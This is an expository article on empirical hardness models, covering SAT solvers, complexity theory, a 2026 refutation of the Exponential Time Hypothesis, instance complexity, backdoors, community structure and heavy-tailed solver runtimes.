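# Empirical hardness models: predicting solver runtime from instance features

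## Satisfiability solvers and what worst-case complexity leaves open

An empirical hardness model is a function learned from data that estimates how long a given program will take on a given problem instance. Its inputs are instance features, which are numbers a computer can quickly calculate from the instance, such as its size or how densely its constraints overlap. In *Empirical Hardness Models*, Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham trace the idea to a study of auctions they published in 2002 as computer scientists at Stanford University. Within two years, they and others had applied it to propositional satisfiability, or SAT, the problem most of the later work is based on. Such models are also of interest beyond solvers, because an overseer, meaning the person or system that must decide whether to accept an AI output, has limited resources for checking and would benefit a good deal from knowing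 in advance which outputs will use them up.

### The problem and its solvers

A SAT instance is a logical formula, written as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables, some of them negated, with "or", and the formula holds when all its clauses hold. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes that happen. Here is an instance with three variables and four clauses:

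1. $a$ or $b$
2. not-$a$ or $c$
3. not-$b$ or $c$
4. not-$a$ or not-$c$

The formula can be solved by hand. If $a$ is true, clause 2 requires $c$ to be true and clause 4 requires $c$ to be false, so $a$ must be false. Clause 1 then requires $b$ to be true, and clause 3 requires $c$ to be true. Clauses 2 and 4 hold because $a$ is false. Since no step left a choice, "$a$ false, $b$ true, $c$ true" is the only assignment that satisfies the formula. A fifth clause, "not-$b$ or not-$c$", would exclude it and make the formula unsatisfiable.

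A formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible assignments, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. A solver is a program that decides SAT instances using a better method.

Backtracking search works much like the hand solution. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. Whenever all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true. If every part of a clause is false, the solver returns to its latest guess and tries the opposite value. The classic version, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. Once both values of the first variable have failed, the search has covered every assignment, so the solver can report that no solution exists. This makes it a complete solver. Its speed depends on how early contradictions appear. In a formula with 100 variables, a contradiction after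 ten variables are set rules out $2^{90}$ assignments, but if contradictions appear only near the bottom of the search tree, the solver has to search most of it.

Plain backtracking keeps no record of why a branch failed, so it can run into the same contradiction thousands of times. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s, fixes this by tracing each contradiction back to the guesses responsible and adding a clause that forbids that combination. In the example, clauses 2 and 4 together yield the clause "not-$a$". In a large formula, a contradiction reached after fifty guesses may depend on only three of them. The learned clause prevents the solver from repeating that combination, and the solver can jump back past the unrelated guesses. Every learned clause follows logically from the original formula, so it removes no solutions and the solver remains complete.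 Most solvers in industrial use follow this design, and they often handle formulas with millions of variables.

Local search starts with a complete assignment, usually a random one, and tries to repair it. The solver picks a clause that fails, flips one of its variables, and repeats. It mostly prefers flips that leave few clauses failing, but occasionally flips at random to escape a dead end. If all three variables in the example start out true, only clause 4 fails, and flipping $a$ gives the solution at once. The method is very fast on some large satisfiable formulas. On an unsatisfiable formula, as Leyton-Brown and colleagues point out, it never terminates, so someone has to stop the run. Because the solver doesn't record which assignments it has ruled out, even a billion unsuccessful flips don't prove that no solution exists.

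### Certificates

A certificate is evidence that lets a third party confirm an answer without trusting the solver that gave it. For a satisfiable formula, the certificate is a satisfying assignment, which takes one bit per variable and can be checked in a single pass through the clauses. For an unsatisfiable formula, the certificate has to rule out every assignment. It is usually a list of derived clauses, each following from earlier ones by a simple rule, that ends in a contradiction. The five-clause formula has a very short certificate. Clauses 2 and 4 give "not-$a$", and clauses 3 and 5 give "not-$b$", which together contradict clause 1.

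Other refutations are enormous. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with $x^2 + y^2 = z^2$ all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and the list of colours that certifies it fits in a kilobyte. No colouring works for the numbers up to 7,825, and the machine proof of this takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much space. A shorter proof may exist, but nobody has found one of ordinary length.

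Many other kinds of checking are asymmetric in the same way. One crashing input proves that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none means ruling out bugs on every input. The parallel is exact for digital circuits, because engineers can translate the question "does any input make this circuit give a wrong output?" into a SAT instance. A satisfying assignment then identifies an input that exposes a bug, and a proof of unsatisfiability shows that the circuit is correct.

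How lopsided the work is depends on how many candidates there are and whether one argument can rule out many at once. A thousand-line formal proof can go wrong in a thousand places, and a checker examines each one. A routine that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, so covering them all requires reasoning about its structure. It also matters whether a flaw is recognisable once found. Nobody can dispute that an assignment violates a clause, but reviewers may well disagree over whether a paragraph in a consultant's report is misleading.

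### NP, coNP and the worst case

Complexity theory builds this asymmetry into its definitions. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT is in NP, with satisfying assignments as the certificates. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. It includes the problem "is this formula unsatisfiable?", because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "no". Nobody has proved whether NP and coNP are the same class, but most researchers expect that they differ. If they do, then in every proof system some unsatisfiable formulas have no proof of polynomial length.

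SAT is also NP-complete, so every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the difficulty with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300.

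All of this concerns the worst case. The worst-case running time of an algorithm on inputs of size $n$ is

$$T(n) = \max_{|x| = n} t(x),$$

where $t(x)$ is the time it takes on the instance $x$. If P and NP differ, then for every SAT algorithm $T(n)$ outgrows every polynomial. That is a statement about a maximum. It does not give the proportion of slow formulas at a given size, or identify a single one of them, and a formula that defeats one solver may be easy for the next. Leyton-Brown and colleagues accordingly call NP-completeness "only a worst-case notion" and observe that the instances people meet in practice are, in many domains, overwhelmingly easier than the worst ones of the same size. Fortnow allows for a gap in both directions. P could equal NP by way of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the two could differ while SAT solvers go on working well on the problems that people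 care about.

An upper bound on worst-case runtime is more informative about a particular instance than a lower bound, because no instance can take longer than the upper bound. Better worst-case algorithms could in principle make runtime prediction unnecessary. A SAT algorithm with a far better worst-case upper bound appeared in the autumn of 2026.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

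The bounds are for 3-SAT, an NP-complete version of SAT in which each clause has at most three variables. Exhaustive search takes on the order of $2^n$ steps. In 1985, Monien and Speckenmeyer published a branching algorithm that reduced this to about $1.618^n$ (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). By August 2026 the record was about $1.307^n$, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems. With 100 variables, these bounds are roughly $10^{30}$, $8 \times 10^{20}$ and $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps. These are large improvements, but each only lowered the constant $c$ in a bound of the form $2^{cn}$.

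In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is some $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT requires time at least $2^{cn}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of variables. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A stronger version, SETH, concerns $k$-SAT, in which clauses may have up to $k$ variables. It states that the best possible exponent approaches that of exhaustive search as $k$ grows. Researchers have derived many other hardness results from the two hypotheses.

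Both are false. On October 26, 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a refutation that its model had found, together with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), again by Fortnow, gives the new running time for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, for any fixed $k$:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

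The exponent still grows with $n$, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, which is what "subexponential" means here. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a separate refutation, also formalised in Lean. A research version of the company's Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Simpler proofs quickly followed. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes one of them, an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

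The bound above changes nothing for someone with a formula to solve, because the factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. With the constant hidden in the $O$ set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the factor still equals 1 at $n = 65{,}536$, which is no gain over exhaustive search, and it reaches one half only at $n = 2^{256}$, a number with 78 digits. The actual constants are far worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the parameters in OpenAI's paper and found that the algorithm that attains the bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store. Some readers hoped that a variant might help with practical SAT solving, but Fortnow replied in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never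 beat CDCL.

Results that assumed ETH or SETH have lost their support, though Computational Complexity notes that their conclusions may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds enough variables to cancel the gain. P versus NP remains open because the new running time, though subexponential, is still far above any polynomial. The worst case of 3-SAT now looks very different from how it looked in the summer of 2026, but the time a CDCL solver needs on a particular circuit has not changed.

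### Auctions of equal size

The study that started the field dealt with an optimisation problem. In a combinatorial auction, bidders make offers for bundles of goods, and each bundle must be sold whole or not at all. The seller has to choose the set of bids that brings in the most money without selling anything twice. Given offers of 10 for goods A and B together, 9 for B and C together, and 4 for C alone, the seller does best by accepting the first and last offers, for a total of 14. With a thousand bids, the choice requires substantial computation, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

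Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham, in *Learning the Empirical Hardness of Optimization Problems*, generated auctions with nine standard random generators and solved them with CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package. Auctions with more goods and more bids were already known to usually take longer to solve, so the researchers held both numbers constant to find what else affected runtime. Many solvers start by deleting pointless bids, those for which another bid offers at least as much for the same goods or a subset of them. Two auctions with the same number of bids can therefore differ greatly in effective size, so the researchers counted only the bids that remained after deletion.

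They assembled three collections of auctions, with all the auctions in a collection the same size. The largest collection held 4,500 auctions, each with 1,000 bids and 256 goods. Across the three, solution times ran from 0.01 seconds to 22 hours, a factor of nearly eight million. The full range is wider still, because they stopped any run that had examined 130,000 nodes of the search tree. Differences between the collections do not explain this range. Within the largest one, some generators produced only easy auctions and others almost only hard ones, but most produced auctions whose solution times differed by several orders of magnitude.

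Earlier work on SAT had tied the difficulty of random formulas to a single number, the ratio of clauses to variables. Auctions had no comparable number. They had dozens of plausible features and many generators, each with its own parameters, and because every auction has a feasible outcome, there was no boundary between solvable and unsolvable instances where the hard ones might cluster. Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and Shoham therefore asked whether a computer could learn to predict running time from examples. They used about three years of processor time to collect the data, reduced each auction to 25 features, and fitted a weighted sum of these to the logarithm of CPLEX's running time. For auctions not used in the fitting, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true time in 93 percent of cases.

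## What it means for a single instance to be hard

Worst-case bounds describe infinite families of instances, and in that sense a single instance has no complexity. The answer to any SAT instance, however large, is "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. Both programs fail on other formulas, but adding a one-entry table to an ordinary solver lets it answer the chosen formula almost immediately and stay correct on all others. The solver prints the stored answer if its input matches the stored formula, and otherwise solves the input as before.

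The same patch works for any finite list of instances. *Instance Complexity* (Ko, Orponen and colleagues, 1991) explains that it also prevents an earlier concept, the complexity core, from identifying individual hard instances. A core is an infinite set of instances on which every correct algorithm exceeds every polynomial time bound, apart from finitely many exceptions. Every solvable problem outside P has one. But because of the exceptions, adding or removing any single instance still leaves a core, so we can't learn anything about an instance from its membership in a core.

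### Fixing the solver in advance

The simplest way to define the hardness of an instance $x$ is to choose a solver $S$ and a machine before looking at $x$, then take the time $t_S(x)$ that $S$ needs on it. Empirical hardness models predict this time. Anyone can measure it, but it may reflect a quirk of the solver, such as an unlucky branching order.

A broader definition calls an instance hard if every solver in some set is slow on it, and measures its hardness as the minimum runtime $t_S(x)$ over the set. This removes the quirks of individual solvers, but the set must be fixed before anyone sees the instance. If the set contained all correct programs, then for every instance it would include one that stores the answer and looks it up, so no instance would be hard.

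### Counting the length of the program

Instance complexity, which Ko and colleagues introduced, allows the table but charges for it. A program may answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". It must never give a wrong answer on any input, and it must finish within a time limit $t$, which depends on the input's length. The instance complexity of $x$ for a problem $A$ is the length of the shortest such program that decides $x$:

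$$ic^t(x : A) = \min\{\,|p| : p \text{ is never wrong about } A,\ p \text{ keeps to } t,\ p(x) \neq \text{"don't know"}\,\}.$$

One program that always qualifies stores a description of $x$ with its answer and outputs "don't know" for every other input. It is roughly as long as the shortest program that prints $x$ within the time limit. That length is called the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, and instance complexity can never be much larger. An instance is intrinsically hard when no qualifying program is much shorter, so the only fast way to decide it is to store its answer in advance.

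Ko and colleagues proved that a problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, a single constant bounds the instance complexity of all its instances. They also proved that if the complexity classes exponential time and nondeterministic exponential time differ, SAT has infinitely many intrinsically hard instances for every polynomial time limit. They conjectured that every problem too hard for a given time limit has such instances. Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, refuted a version of this conjecture for undecidable problems. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, confirmed the conjecture for the hardest problems in exponential time.

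Buhrman, Galke and Meichanetzidis (2025), in *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage*, proved two results about this measure. First, when a program decides $x$ and is $d$ bits shorter than the shortest program that recognises $x$, the number of other instances it decides grows roughly as $2^{d/2}$. An easy instance therefore belongs to a large family that the same program decides. Second, an instance's hardness depends on the kind of machine. If factoring whole numbers is as hard for ordinary computers as most researchers believe, there are infinitely many satisfiable formulas that a short, fast quantum program decides and no comparably short classical program does, even with far more time.

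Instance complexity is no use for predicting runtime. Ko and colleagues left open whether a computer can calculate it exactly, and their method of approximating it runs exponentially many programs on exponentially many inputs. Some formulas that take solvers a long time also have low instance complexity. If a short rule generates a formula with a million clauses, a short program can recognise the formula and print its answer, even if every existing solver would run for years on it. People who want to predict runtimes have therefore looked for visible properties that make formulas slow to solve.

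### The ratio of clauses to variables

The best-known candidate for what makes an instance hard is the ratio of clauses to variables in random 3-SAT. To generate a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, one picks three different variables at random for each clause and negates each with probability one half. Almost all such formulas are satisfiable when $m/n$ is well below 4.26, and almost none are when it is well above. In the early 1990s researchers noticed that solvers are also slowest near 4.26. Most guesses lead to a solution when there are few clauses, and contradictions cut the search short when there are many. *Randomness and Structure* (Gomes and Walsh, 2006) explains that in between, setting a variable leaves a smaller formula much like the original, so the solver has to search deep into the tree to determine whether its earlier choices were right.

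In 2026 Carenini proved that a sharp satisfiability threshold exists for every clause length of three or more, and *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) gives an exposition of OpenAI's proof. Achlioptas and Vorobyev showed in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (2026) that the threshold for 3-SAT is at most 4.26678429403, the value physicists had predicted, rounded up. These results locate the change in satisfiability but do not establish where a solver slows down.

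Even at the threshold, the ratio of clauses to variables leaves most of the variation in runtime unexplained. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* (Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues, 2014) reports runtimes for march_hi, one of the best solvers for random formulas, on random formulas with 400 variables. The average runtime peaked at a ratio of 4.26, but individual runtimes at that ratio differed by a factor of more than 100. Satisfiable formulas varied more than unsatisfiable ones, partly because a solver can stop at the first solution it finds.

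Random 3-SAT formulas of the same size can differ greatly in how many solutions they have. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so a random formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses has $2^n(7/8)^m$ solutions on average. For 400 variables and 4.26 clauses per variable, that is about $2^{72}$, although roughly half the formulas have no solution. A small number of formulas with vast numbers of solutions pull up the average.

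The peak also depends on the solver. In 2003 Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues, in *Random 3-SAT*, held the ratio fixed, increased the number of variables, and checked whether the median runtime grew polynomially or exponentially. They tested three programs that work in very different ways:

| Program | Method | Ratio at which growth becomes exponential |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Backtracking search with clause learning | About 3.8 |
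| CPLEX | Optimisation with linear inequalities | About 3 |
| CUDD | Builds a diagram of all the solutions | Between 0.1 and 0.5 |

The running times of GRASP and CPLEX became exponential at clause-to-variable ratios well below the threshold, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable. CUDD's running time had no peak near the threshold of 4.26. Random formulas with a ratio of 2 are typically easy for GRASP, but CUDD's running time on them grows exponentially.

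The clause-to-variable ratio is an even weaker predictor of hardness outside random formulas. In *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) point out that one can generate both easy and hard formulas with the same ratio, and that industrial formulas, such as those from hardware verification, have no well-defined threshold.

### Exceptionally hard instances

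The medians also hide rare formulas that are far harder than the rest. In *The Hardest Random SAT Problems*, Gent and Walsh (1994) counted the branches in a plain backtracking solver's search tree. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 formulas at each of 30 ratios, with 150 variables and clauses of varying length. The median was highest at a ratio of 3.8, where it was 18 branches and the worst formula took 8,982. At a ratio of 2.6, where most formulas were satisfiable and easy, one formula took 981,018. The mean at that ratio was 1,009 branches, and this one formula contributed 981 of them.

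They then compared 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables at each of two ratios:

| Ratio | Share satisfiable | Median branches | Mean branches | Most branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Nearly all | 1 | 2.34 | 98,996 |
| 4.3 | 57% | 125 | 146 | 1,670 |

The hardest formula in the easy region was almost 60 times as hard as the hardest one at the peak. It was also the only one of the 100,000 formulas at its ratio to need more than 1,000 branches. Gent and Walsh called this evidence tentative.

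Their explanation was a "constraint gap". When a formula has few clauses, setting one variable rarely forces the value of another, so the solver must guess more often. In the experiment with 150 variables, the solver deduced the fewest values per guess at a ratio of 2.4, and its searches were deepest between 2.6 and 2.8. If a bad early guess leaves an unsatisfiable remainder, the solver must search deeply on every branch to rule that remainder out.

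Gent and Walsh expected that better algorithms would still run into such hard formulas. Twelve years later, Gomes and Walsh attributed the difficulty to early branching mistakes and reported that better branching rules, smarter backtracking and restarts greatly reduce their impact. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the solver's choices. A formula may take a million branches after one first guess and ten after another, and the number of branches can vary just as widely between runs of a randomised solver on the same formula. Gent and Walsh also tested GSAT, a local search solver, and found no strong evidence of the same behaviour.

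### Backbones and backdoors

A satisfiable formula can also be hard because of its backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. A large backbone gives a backtracking solver many opportunities to guess a variable wrongly, and each wrong guess leaves an unsatisfiable formula that the solver has to refute.

SAT is solvable in polynomial time when every clause has two variables. Adding any fixed proportion of three-variable clauses makes the problem NP-complete, but Gomes and Walsh report that random mixtures stay easy in practice until about 40 percent of the clauses have three variables. At around the same proportion, the backbone's growth at the satisfiability threshold changes from gradual to abrupt.

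However, a large backbone is neither sufficient nor necessary for hardness. The four-clause formula in the previous section has one solution, so all three variables are in its backbone, yet a solver needs only one guess. The abrupt change is also an unreliable sign of difficulty, because some NP-complete problems have gradual transitions.

A set of variables is a backdoor if some way of setting them lets a sub-solver find a solution to the formula. A sub-solver is a fast procedure that solves some formulas and fails on others, typically unit propagation, which repeatedly fills in values that the clauses force. The set is a strong backdoor if, for every way of setting its variables, the sub-solver either finds a solution or proves that none exists with that setting. In the four-clause formula, $a$ alone is a strong backdoor, because unit propagation settles the rest whichever value $a$ has.

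Small backdoors would explain why solvers can handle huge industrial formulas. With a known backdoor of $b$ variables, a solver has to try at most $2^b$ settings. Gomes and Walsh cite a logistics planning formula with nearly 7,000 variables and a backdoor of 12, which means at most 4,096 settings. In random 3-SAT, backdoors seem to contain about 30 percent of the variables. A formula with 400 variables would then have a backdoor of about 120, and $2^{120}$ settings are far too many to try.

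A solver's input does not identify the backdoor. There are about $3 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables from 7,000, and finding a small backdoor is itself generally intractable. A good branching rule may find one early or may miss it. This may be why, in experiments cited by Li and colleagues, backdoor size did not correlate strongly with the runtimes of clause-learning solvers.

### Community structure

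Industrial formulas usually describe systems that people designed in parts, and the parts may remain visible in the formula. To look for them, researchers draw a graph with one node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. A community is a group of variables with many edges inside it and few leading out. The usual measure of how well a graph divides into communities is modularity:

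$$Q = \frac{1}{2|E|} \sum_{u,v} \left[A_{uv} - \frac{d(u)\,d(v)}{2|E|}\right]\delta(u,v).$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges, $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins variables $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise, $d(u)$ is the number of edges at $u$, and $\delta(u,v)$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Modularity compares the number of edges inside communities with the number expected if edges joined variables at random. Industrial formulas tend to score close to 1 and random ones close to 0, and earlier studies found that formulas with higher modularity tend to be faster to solve.

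Mull and colleagues showed that high modularity does not guarantee an easy formula by constructing highly modular formulas that require exponentially long refutations. One can hide a hard random formula inside a single community, or among the edges between communities, without lowering the modularity score much. Industrial formulas also vary in structure. In *The Fractal Dimension of SAT Formulas*, Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues (2013) found that most industrial families, unlike random formulas, look similar at different scales, but that a few, including the velev family, do not.

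Li and colleagues tried to repair the idea by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones. They described each formula by 49 numbers, most of them about this hierarchy, and trained a model to predict the logarithm of the runtime of MapleSAT, a leading clause-learning solver. The model accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in log runtime ($R^2 = 0.83$). Models trained separately on each category of formula reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 on the most predictable category but only 0.48 on formulas from cryptography.

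The training set excluded every formula that MapleSAT had failed to solve within 5,000 seconds, along with those it had solved in zero seconds. That left 1,880 of the 10,869 formulas in the collection, spread evenly over the categories. Excluding the timeouts avoids runs with no known finishing time, but it also removes the cases that matter most to someone who needs a warning. The score therefore doesn't measure whether the model would recognise a formula that takes a week. The model could not predict a week anyway, because this type of model averages the runtimes it saw in training, all of which were under 5,000 seconds. Nor can a user apply the same filter to a new formula, since they need the model to predict whether it will time out.

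Li and colleagues also varied the structure directly, using a generator of artificial formulas. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. These experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation, but if everything else stays fixed, both changes also enlarge the formula, so size may account for part of the effect. Favourable values also don't guarantee short refutations, because for several combinations of them, Li and colleagues could still construct formulas whose shortest refutations grow faster than any polynomial.

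### The length of the shortest resolution proof

The properties so far correlate with hardness, with exceptions in both directions. Proof length gives a guarantee, but only for certain solvers. A resolution refutation is a proof of unsatisfiability in which every step derives "$A$ or $B$" from "$A$ or $x$" and "$B$ or not-$x$".

A clause-learning solver that reports "unsatisfiable" has, in effect, constructed such a refutation. Each time it reaches a contradiction, it derives a new clause by applying the resolution rule to existing clauses, at most about once per variable. If it reaches $N$ contradictions on a formula with $n$ variables, its run therefore yields a refutation of roughly $nN$ clauses. If every refutation of the formula is enormous, $N$ must be enormous too, whatever guesses the solver makes and however often it restarts.

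In 1988 Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random unsatisfiable formulas almost always require exponentially large resolution refutations. Their result applies when the ratio of clauses to variables is fixed and high enough that nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable, which Coarfa and colleagues put at above 5.2 for 3-SAT. For such a ratio, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, with probability approaching 1 as the number of variables $n$ grows, every resolution refutation has at least $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ clauses.

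A later proof by Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson shows why:

1. In a random formula, any small group of clauses is satisfiable, because its clauses have few variables in common. A contradiction must therefore draw on a number of clauses proportional to $n$.
2. Each step of a refutation combines two earlier clauses, so the number of original clauses needed to imply the result is at most the sum for those two. Somewhere between the original clauses, which need one each, and the final contradiction, there must be a derived clause that needs a moderately large group.
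3. In any group of that size, many variables appear in only one clause of the group. Each of them must appear in the derived clause. Otherwise one could change its value to satisfy the single clause it affects, and the group would not imply the derived clause after all.
4. The derived clause is therefore very long. Ben-Sasson and Wigderson proved that any formula with a short refutation also has one in which all clauses are fairly short, so no short refutation exists.

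The property used in steps 1 and 3 is called expansion, and according to Li and colleagues, all known lower bounds for resolution rely on it. They therefore tried to show that a good community hierarchy rules out large expanding parts, but succeeded only under strict conditions.

The theorem does not depend on whether P equals NP or on what other algorithms can do, so it still holds after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Together, the two results imply that the new algorithms take fewer steps than any clause-learning solver on large enough random unsatisfiable formulas, although only at sizes that no computer could store.

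The bound describes how runtime grows but does not give the runtime at any particular size. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that random formulas at the threshold take milliseconds with 100 variables and about a day with 600, so runtime doubles, on average, with roughly every 20 extra variables.

Proof length is also an imperfect measure of hardness. A short refutation helps only if the solver finds it. A satisfiable formula has no refutation, but a wrong guess can still leave the solver with an unsatisfiable remainder that takes exponentially long to refute. Achlioptas, Beame and Molloy used this to show that one backtracking solver takes exponential time at a clause-to-variable ratio of 3.81, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable.

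The bound also doesn't apply to solvers that use other rules. For example, a formula might state that 101 pigeons fit into 100 holes with no two sharing a hole. Resolution refutations of such formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes, so a clause-learning solver could run for an impractically long time. A method that can add inequalities finishes quickly by counting the pigeons and the holes.

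### Scores for pairs of instance and solver

A hardness score therefore always describes an instance paired with a solver, so "this formula is hard" is incomplete without the solver's name. A score for a set of solvers applies only to that set, and a score in seconds also depends on the machine. Leyton-Brown and colleagues accept this limitation in their work on auctions, and doubt that hardness independent of any algorithm "is even well-defined".

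Someone who replaces a solver, or changes its settings substantially, needs new runtimes to learn how instance features relate to runtime, but can often keep the same features. Leyton-Brown and colleagues repeated their analysis of random 3-SAT with two other solvers, kcnfs and satz, and again found that brief runs of local search and statistics of the formula's graph were among the most informative features. If models for several solvers are alike, the solvers may work in similar ways, or the models may reflect a property of the formulas that affects all of those solvers.

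## Heavy-tailed runtimes and restarts

Many solvers make some of their choices at random, so their runtime can vary between runs on the same instance. One run may need a single backtrack and another more than 100,000. Such a solver has a runtime distribution on each instance, meaning the spread of runtimes over many runs.

Randomising a backtracking solver takes only a small change. The solver normally scores the variables it could branch on and takes the best. If several score within a few percent of the best, it can instead pick one of them at random and still be a complete solver. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) report in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that solvers randomised this way solved some of the "exceptionally hard" formulas of the previous section quickly on some runs.

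Ryvchin and Strichman (2008) point out that every random seed defines a deterministic solver. A deterministic solver's single runtime on an instance is therefore much like one draw from a randomized solver's runtime distribution.

### Power-law tails

A runtime $X$ has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks only as a power of $x$ when $x$ is large:

$$P(X > x) \sim C x^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2.$$

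$C$ is a constant, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. In an exponential distribution, the share of unfinished runs halves each time a fixed amount of time passes. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the elapsed time by a constant factor. If $\alpha = 0.5$, running ten times as long cuts the unfinished share by a factor of only about three, however long the runs have already lasted.

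The mean of a runtime is the area under its tail curve:

$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > x)\,dx.$$

A heavy-tailed runtime always has infinite variance, because the variance depends on $E[X^2] = 2\int_0^\infty x\,P(X > x)\,dx$, which is infinite for every $\alpha$ below 2. The mean is also infinite when $\alpha \le 1$, because the area under $x^{-\alpha}$ is then infinite. The median stays finite and may be very small.

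The standard example is a random walk in which each step goes left or right on the toss of a coin. The walk returns to its starting point with probability 1, and half the time it does so in two steps, but the expected return time is infinite. The return time has $\alpha = 0.5$. When Gomes and colleagues simulated 10,000 such walks, about 1 percent took more than 5,000 steps to return.

### Ten thousand runs on one instance

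In their main experiments, they ran a randomised solver 10,000 times on the same instance. One instance was a quasigroup completion problem of order 11, an 11-by-11 grid with 30 percent of its cells already filled. The solver has to fill the rest so that each of 11 symbols appears once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 percent were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. Those runs alone add at least 500 backtracks to the mean. As more runs came in, the mean kept jumping and never settled, whereas the median quickly stabilised at 1.

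The second instance was a school timetable encoded as SAT. Eighty percent of the runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but five percent had found none after 1,000,000. The solver was complete and a solution existed, so the unfinished runs would have succeeded eventually.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used roughly the longest 30 percent of the runs on each instance. They usually stopped runs at a million backtracks, so they adapted a standard estimator to handle censored runs, which are known only to need more backtracks than the cutoff. The last column of the table, calculated from $\alpha$, gives the chance that a run already in the tail will last ten times as long as it has so far.

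| Instance | Estimated $\alpha$ | Chance of lasting ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Quasigroup, order 11, 30% filled | 0.47 | 34% |
| School timetable | 0.22 | 60% |
| Logistics planning, solver Satz | 0.36 | 44% |
| Logistics planning, solver Relsat | 0.67 | 21% |
| Register allocation in a compiler | 0.10 | 79% |

All these values are below 1, where the mean is infinite. The two logistics rows are for the same instance. Relsat learns from contradictions and Satz does not, which probably explains Relsat's lighter tail, though the two programs also differ in other ways.

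Heavy tails appeared in most solvable instances that required substantial search. They were absent from some easy instances and from every unsolvable instance tested.

### A model with expensive mistakes

Chen, Gomes and Selman (2001), in *Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search*, showed how such tails can arise from the shape of a search tree. Their imbalanced-tree model fits the idea of a backdoor, the small set of variables that makes the rest of a formula easy once the solver has set them correctly. Suppose the solver misses the backdoor with probability $p$ at each opportunity, and each miss multiplies the work by $b$. A run with exactly $i$ misses then has probability $(1-p)p^i$ and costs $b^i$. The derivation of the tail takes three steps:

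1. A run costs at least $b^i$ if it has at least $i$ misses, so $P(X \ge b^i) = p^i$.
2. Setting $x = b^i$ gives $i = \log_b x$, and therefore $P(X \ge x) = p^{\log_b x}$.
3. This equals $x^{-\log_b(1/p)}$, which is a power law with $\alpha = \log_b(1/p)$.

Runtimes grow exponentially with the number of misses while their probabilities shrink exponentially, so runtimes follow a power law. With $p = 0.6$ and $b = 2$, $\alpha$ is $\log_2(1/0.6)$, or about 0.74. The median runtime is 2, but about 0.6 percent of runs have a runtime of at least 1,024, and one in 27,000 has a runtime of more than a million. Runs with $i$ misses contribute $0.4 \times 1.2^i$ to the mean, which is infinite because these contributions grow with $i$.

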